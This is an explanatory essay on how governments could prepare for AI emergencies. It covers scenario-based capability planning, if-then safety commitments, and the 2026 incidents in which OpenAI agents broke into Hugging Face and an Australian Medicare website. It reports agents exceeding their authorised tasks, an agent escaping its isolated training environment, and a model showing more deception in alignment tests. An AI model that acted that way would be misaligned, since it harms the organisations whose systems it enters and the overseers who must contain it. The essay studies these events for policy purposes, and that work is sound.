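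But one of the other three scenarios was a major hurricane. In 2004 FEMA had paid for an exercise, Hurricane Pam, in which a hurricane flooded New Orleans and many residents had no car to leave in. Officials had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina arrived. A better list of scenarios would not have prevented the collapse of some floodwalls, which failed before the water reached the height they were designed to hold. The auditors also found that 30 of the 36 capabilities on the government's list were useful in both natural disasters and terrorist attacks. The final version of that list did not appear until September 2007.

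The emphasis on terrorism therefore helps to explain how the government spent its money, but it explains little of what went wrong in New Orleans. Officials already knew that the city needed buses, boats and a clear chain of command. Adding AI to a list of scenarios won't help much unless somebody finishes the plan for an AI emergency and pays for what it requires.

### Testing a plan against many futures

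Robust decision making lets planners start without ranking the possible futures. They list what they cannot predict, test a plan in each combination of circumstances, find out why it fails and improve it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes this as asking which actions hold up across many futures instead of asking what will happen.

Suppose a government wants a team that can stop an AI system that has escaped from its developer. Officials don't know whether the developer would report the escape promptly. They don't know whether the system would do harm within hours or only after weeks, or whether it would be running on computers at home or abroad. Three unknowns with two possibilities each make

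2 × 2 × 2 = 8 futures.

The cheapest plan is a team that works office hours, waits for the developer to call and can give orders only to domestic computing companies. This plan works only if the developer calls, the harm unfolds slowly and the computers involved are in the country.

Planners next look for causes that the failures share and identify an improvement for each. The team could work around the clock, do its own monitoring, or make agreements with foreign governments.

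| Plan | Futures in which it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Basic team | 1 of 8 |
| Basic team with any one improvement | 2 of 8 |
| Basic team with any two improvements | 4 of 8 |
| Basic team with all three improvements | 8 of 8 |

Any one improvement on its own adds only one future, but all three together add seven, so a finance ministry that judged each request separately might reject all of them.

The planners then compare the costs and decide how many futures they can afford to cover. They also choose signs that would lead them to repeat the exercise, such as a large shift of computing abroad. Real studies use computer models and hundreds of futures. Probability still matters at the end, because a plan that covers half of the futures is poor if the other half are the likely ones. But by then the planners know which probabilities affect the decision and can concentrate on estimating those.

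### Rating capabilities for AI emergencies

Mengesha and colleagues used similar reasoning to work out what governments would need in an AI emergency, but they used written judgements instead of the computer model. Their method, capability-based planning, comes from the American military.

The researchers chose four kinds of emergency: loss of control over an AI system, the use of AI to seize power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they picked three features, each with two possible values. A cyberattack, for example, can be deliberate or accidental, the AI can be available to a few people or many, and it can act alone or need a person's approval. They then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. If several fitted, they took the most severe. They aimed for a varied set of scenarios rather than the most likely ones, and ended up with a library of just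 under 30.

They also listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing an AI system by cutting off its computing power. For each scenario, a rater decides whether the emergency requires the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores the capability from one to three on how much it helps and, separately, on how much harm using it would cause.

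A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on what it cares about most.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It helps at least partly and the response fails without it |
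| Worst case | It meets the "no substitute" rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

The capability's score is then

score = scenarios in which it counts ÷ all scenarios considered.

Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking. Two forms of coordination, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that if this result holds up, a government could begin preparing before agreeing on the odds or how much risk to accept.

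The exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios. Coordination is useful in almost every scenario but seldom ends a crisis by itself. Containing an AI system already in use counted in 32% under the same rule, the highest share.

The agreement among the other four rules was likely, because they all count a capability that helps at least partly. The only rule that requires more than partial help produces a clearly different ranking. Counting scenarios also favours general capabilities over specialised ones, because a specialised capability applies in fewer scenarios.

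### What only the worst cases required

Nine of the 13 capabilities that the team rated were useful in scenarios that would be global catastrophes but would not threaten human existence. The other four were useful only in existential scenarios, and all were ways to contain AI by cutting off its computing power, the model itself, the services through which people use it, or the infrastructure it depends on. Preparing for existential scenarios as well might therefore require only a few more capabilities.

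The division may not be so clear. Containing a system already in use was decisive in 32% of scenarios, or eight or nine, but the team rated only seven as existential, so containment must also have been decisive in some that were not rated existential. The team had not rated the severity of the cyberattack scenarios, which may explain the difference.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that had most of them might still fail. The team estimated the gap between what governments would need and what they could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 57% for seizures of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing health and security agencies could do part of the work.

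### The limits of the pilot

These figures are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and none was rated more than twice. The researchers did the ratings themselves and had to guess how well governments would do things no government has ever tried. Rating everything properly would take thousands of expert judgements. The researchers say the specific rankings are tentative.

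The scenarios also lean towards fast progress in AI. The team compared them with five possible worlds that the British government described for 2030. Every scenario could occur in at least two of those worlds, but most were hard to fit into Slow Burn, in which AI advances slowly.

A more basic problem for planners is that every scenario in the library is an emergency. A capability rated "no regret" therefore helps in many different crises, but it may not be worth having if no crisis comes. The ratings measure the harm done by using a capability but not the annual cost of keeping it ready. This limitation hardly matters for the team's main recommendation, to name a lead agency for each kind of AI emergency and check that it knows whom to call. It matters much more for a permanent force of specialists, or for a legal power that a future government might abuse.

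The choice of scenarios can also bias the results, as the American list showed. Mengesha and colleagues gave every scenario equal weight, so adding five more cyberattack scenarios would raise the score of any capability that helps against cyberattacks. They acknowledge this and argue that declaring how they chose the scenarios is better than pretending to be neutral. They also acknowledge that the method shows what to prepare but not when to pay for it.

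A finance ministry would also want some idea of the odds. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance specialists estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already estimate losses this way for imaginary terrorist attacks, including a radioactive bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Keeping the groups apart should stop the writers from inflating the odds of their own stories. The specialists' estimates would still be guesses, but they would help a government decide whether to spend a million dollars or a billion, which the ratings alone cannot do.

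### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to adopt a particular safeguard if tests show that an AI model has reached a particular capability. It is an adaptive plan with the measured capability as its trigger. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon until it had strong protections against theft and misuse.

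A commitment to act only if a dangerous capability appears imposes little burden if it never does. People who disagree about when the capability will appear can still agree on how to respond, which makes such commitments attractive when forecasts range from one year to fifty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all adopted policies of this kind. Mengesha credits them with clear internal triggers, named decision makers and firm promises to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards.

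The trigger is difficult to measure because a laboratory test may not show what a model can do when thousands of people are trying to misuse it. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping to make weapons, although it had not confirmed this. That is a sensible way to handle an uncertain measurement, but it relies on a company deciding against its own commercial interest.

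Developers also set different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Mengesha compares this with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed.

Enforcement is weaker still, because most of these promises are voluntary. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Anthropic has made any slowdown since February 2026 conditional on rivals taking measures it can verify. This is understandable, since a company that stops alone may lose its market without making anyone safer. But if every developer adopts the same condition, none has to stop first. A government could solve this by imposing the same rule on all of them, though it would need staff who could run the tests and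 the power to act on the results.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, computing companies and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in a set of scenarios. The authority running the registry would check these plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger they had set for themselves occurred.

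The best recent example of a developer holding back a model is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved the planned October release because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The tests reportedly found more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

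This shows that a safety test can stop a valuable product, at least for a few weeks. It is weaker evidence that if-then commitments work without outside pressure. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, two months after a serious security incident and while several states were demanding answers. The tests also determined only whether the model could be released. In the incidents that had alarmed the states, OpenAI's agents did the damage during the company's own research, before it had anything to release.

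### The 2026 incidents as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. These events were far less harmful than the emergencies in the planning scenarios but more serious than an ordinary software fault. They are a useful test of whether warnings reach someone who can act on them.

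Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, three days after the activity ended, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI did not notice what its agents were doing until well after the attack had ended and the FBI knew about it.

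The Australian breach took much longer to become known. The dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
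| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its website | 88 |
| 19 September | News has reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister's announcement becomes public | 97 |

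The agent, which had been researching medical spending, saw some unpublished statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised and said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information.

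The nine days the government took would matter more in a severe emergency, when a developer might call for help at once. OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public. The agency's security centre worked around the clock, but staff checked that inbox only once a day, and a weekend passed before they began to test the claim. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this way of notifying the government unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. His complaint is fair, but the government also lacked an obvious place for a foreign AI company to report an emergency. This supports the pilot study's emphasis on coordination, which is cheap to improve.

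Better coordination would still have depended on someone noticing the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. Albanese ordered an investigation into why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review its agents' past behaviour. It has since notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

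### Powers to act

When an OpenAI agent hacked a government portal, Australia had no law that required AI companies to report such incidents. The government then set up a task force to look for gaps in the law and consider whether OpenAI had committed an offence. Officials initially thought an offence unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Ministers planned to introduce an AI safety bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome compulsory reporting.

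Mengesha and colleagues list three reporting laws elsewhere: a European rule in force since August 2026, a Californian law in force since January 2026, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027. They point out that such laws depend on someone in government who can investigate a report and contain the danger, and that nobody has specified who that is.

In the United States, the most visible response came from state lawyers. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced a joint demand from 15 states. Alabama opened an investigation in August, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack. California's suit relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety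 Failures* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

The fines may be trivial. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents that OpenAI reported to investigators as one violation, the two named defendants would owe

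80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day just to review its agents' past behaviour. A court might count many more violations, but California's other requests matter more. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

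According to the complaint in the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators of more than 80. The complaint also describes an agent that escaped from its isolated environment during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The company allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before staff intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI had a working trigger but no response ready.

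A lawsuit can punish a company and change its behaviour, but it is too slow to contain an AI system that is doing harm. Officials would need the power to order a developer or computing company to shut the system down at once. In ordinary conditions, this power is riskier than a duty to report. A false alarm could cut off a service that hospitals and businesses rely on, and a government could use the power against a company it disliked. Legislators could limit the power to emergencies, make each order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it, and compensate customers for mistaken shutdowns.

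A duty to report incidents has much smaller drawbacks. The main one is that an agency could receive so many minor reports that it overlooks a serious one, so it would need enough staff to sort them. The agency could easily test its process by sending itself a mock report on a Friday night and timing how long the report takes to reach someone with the authority to act.
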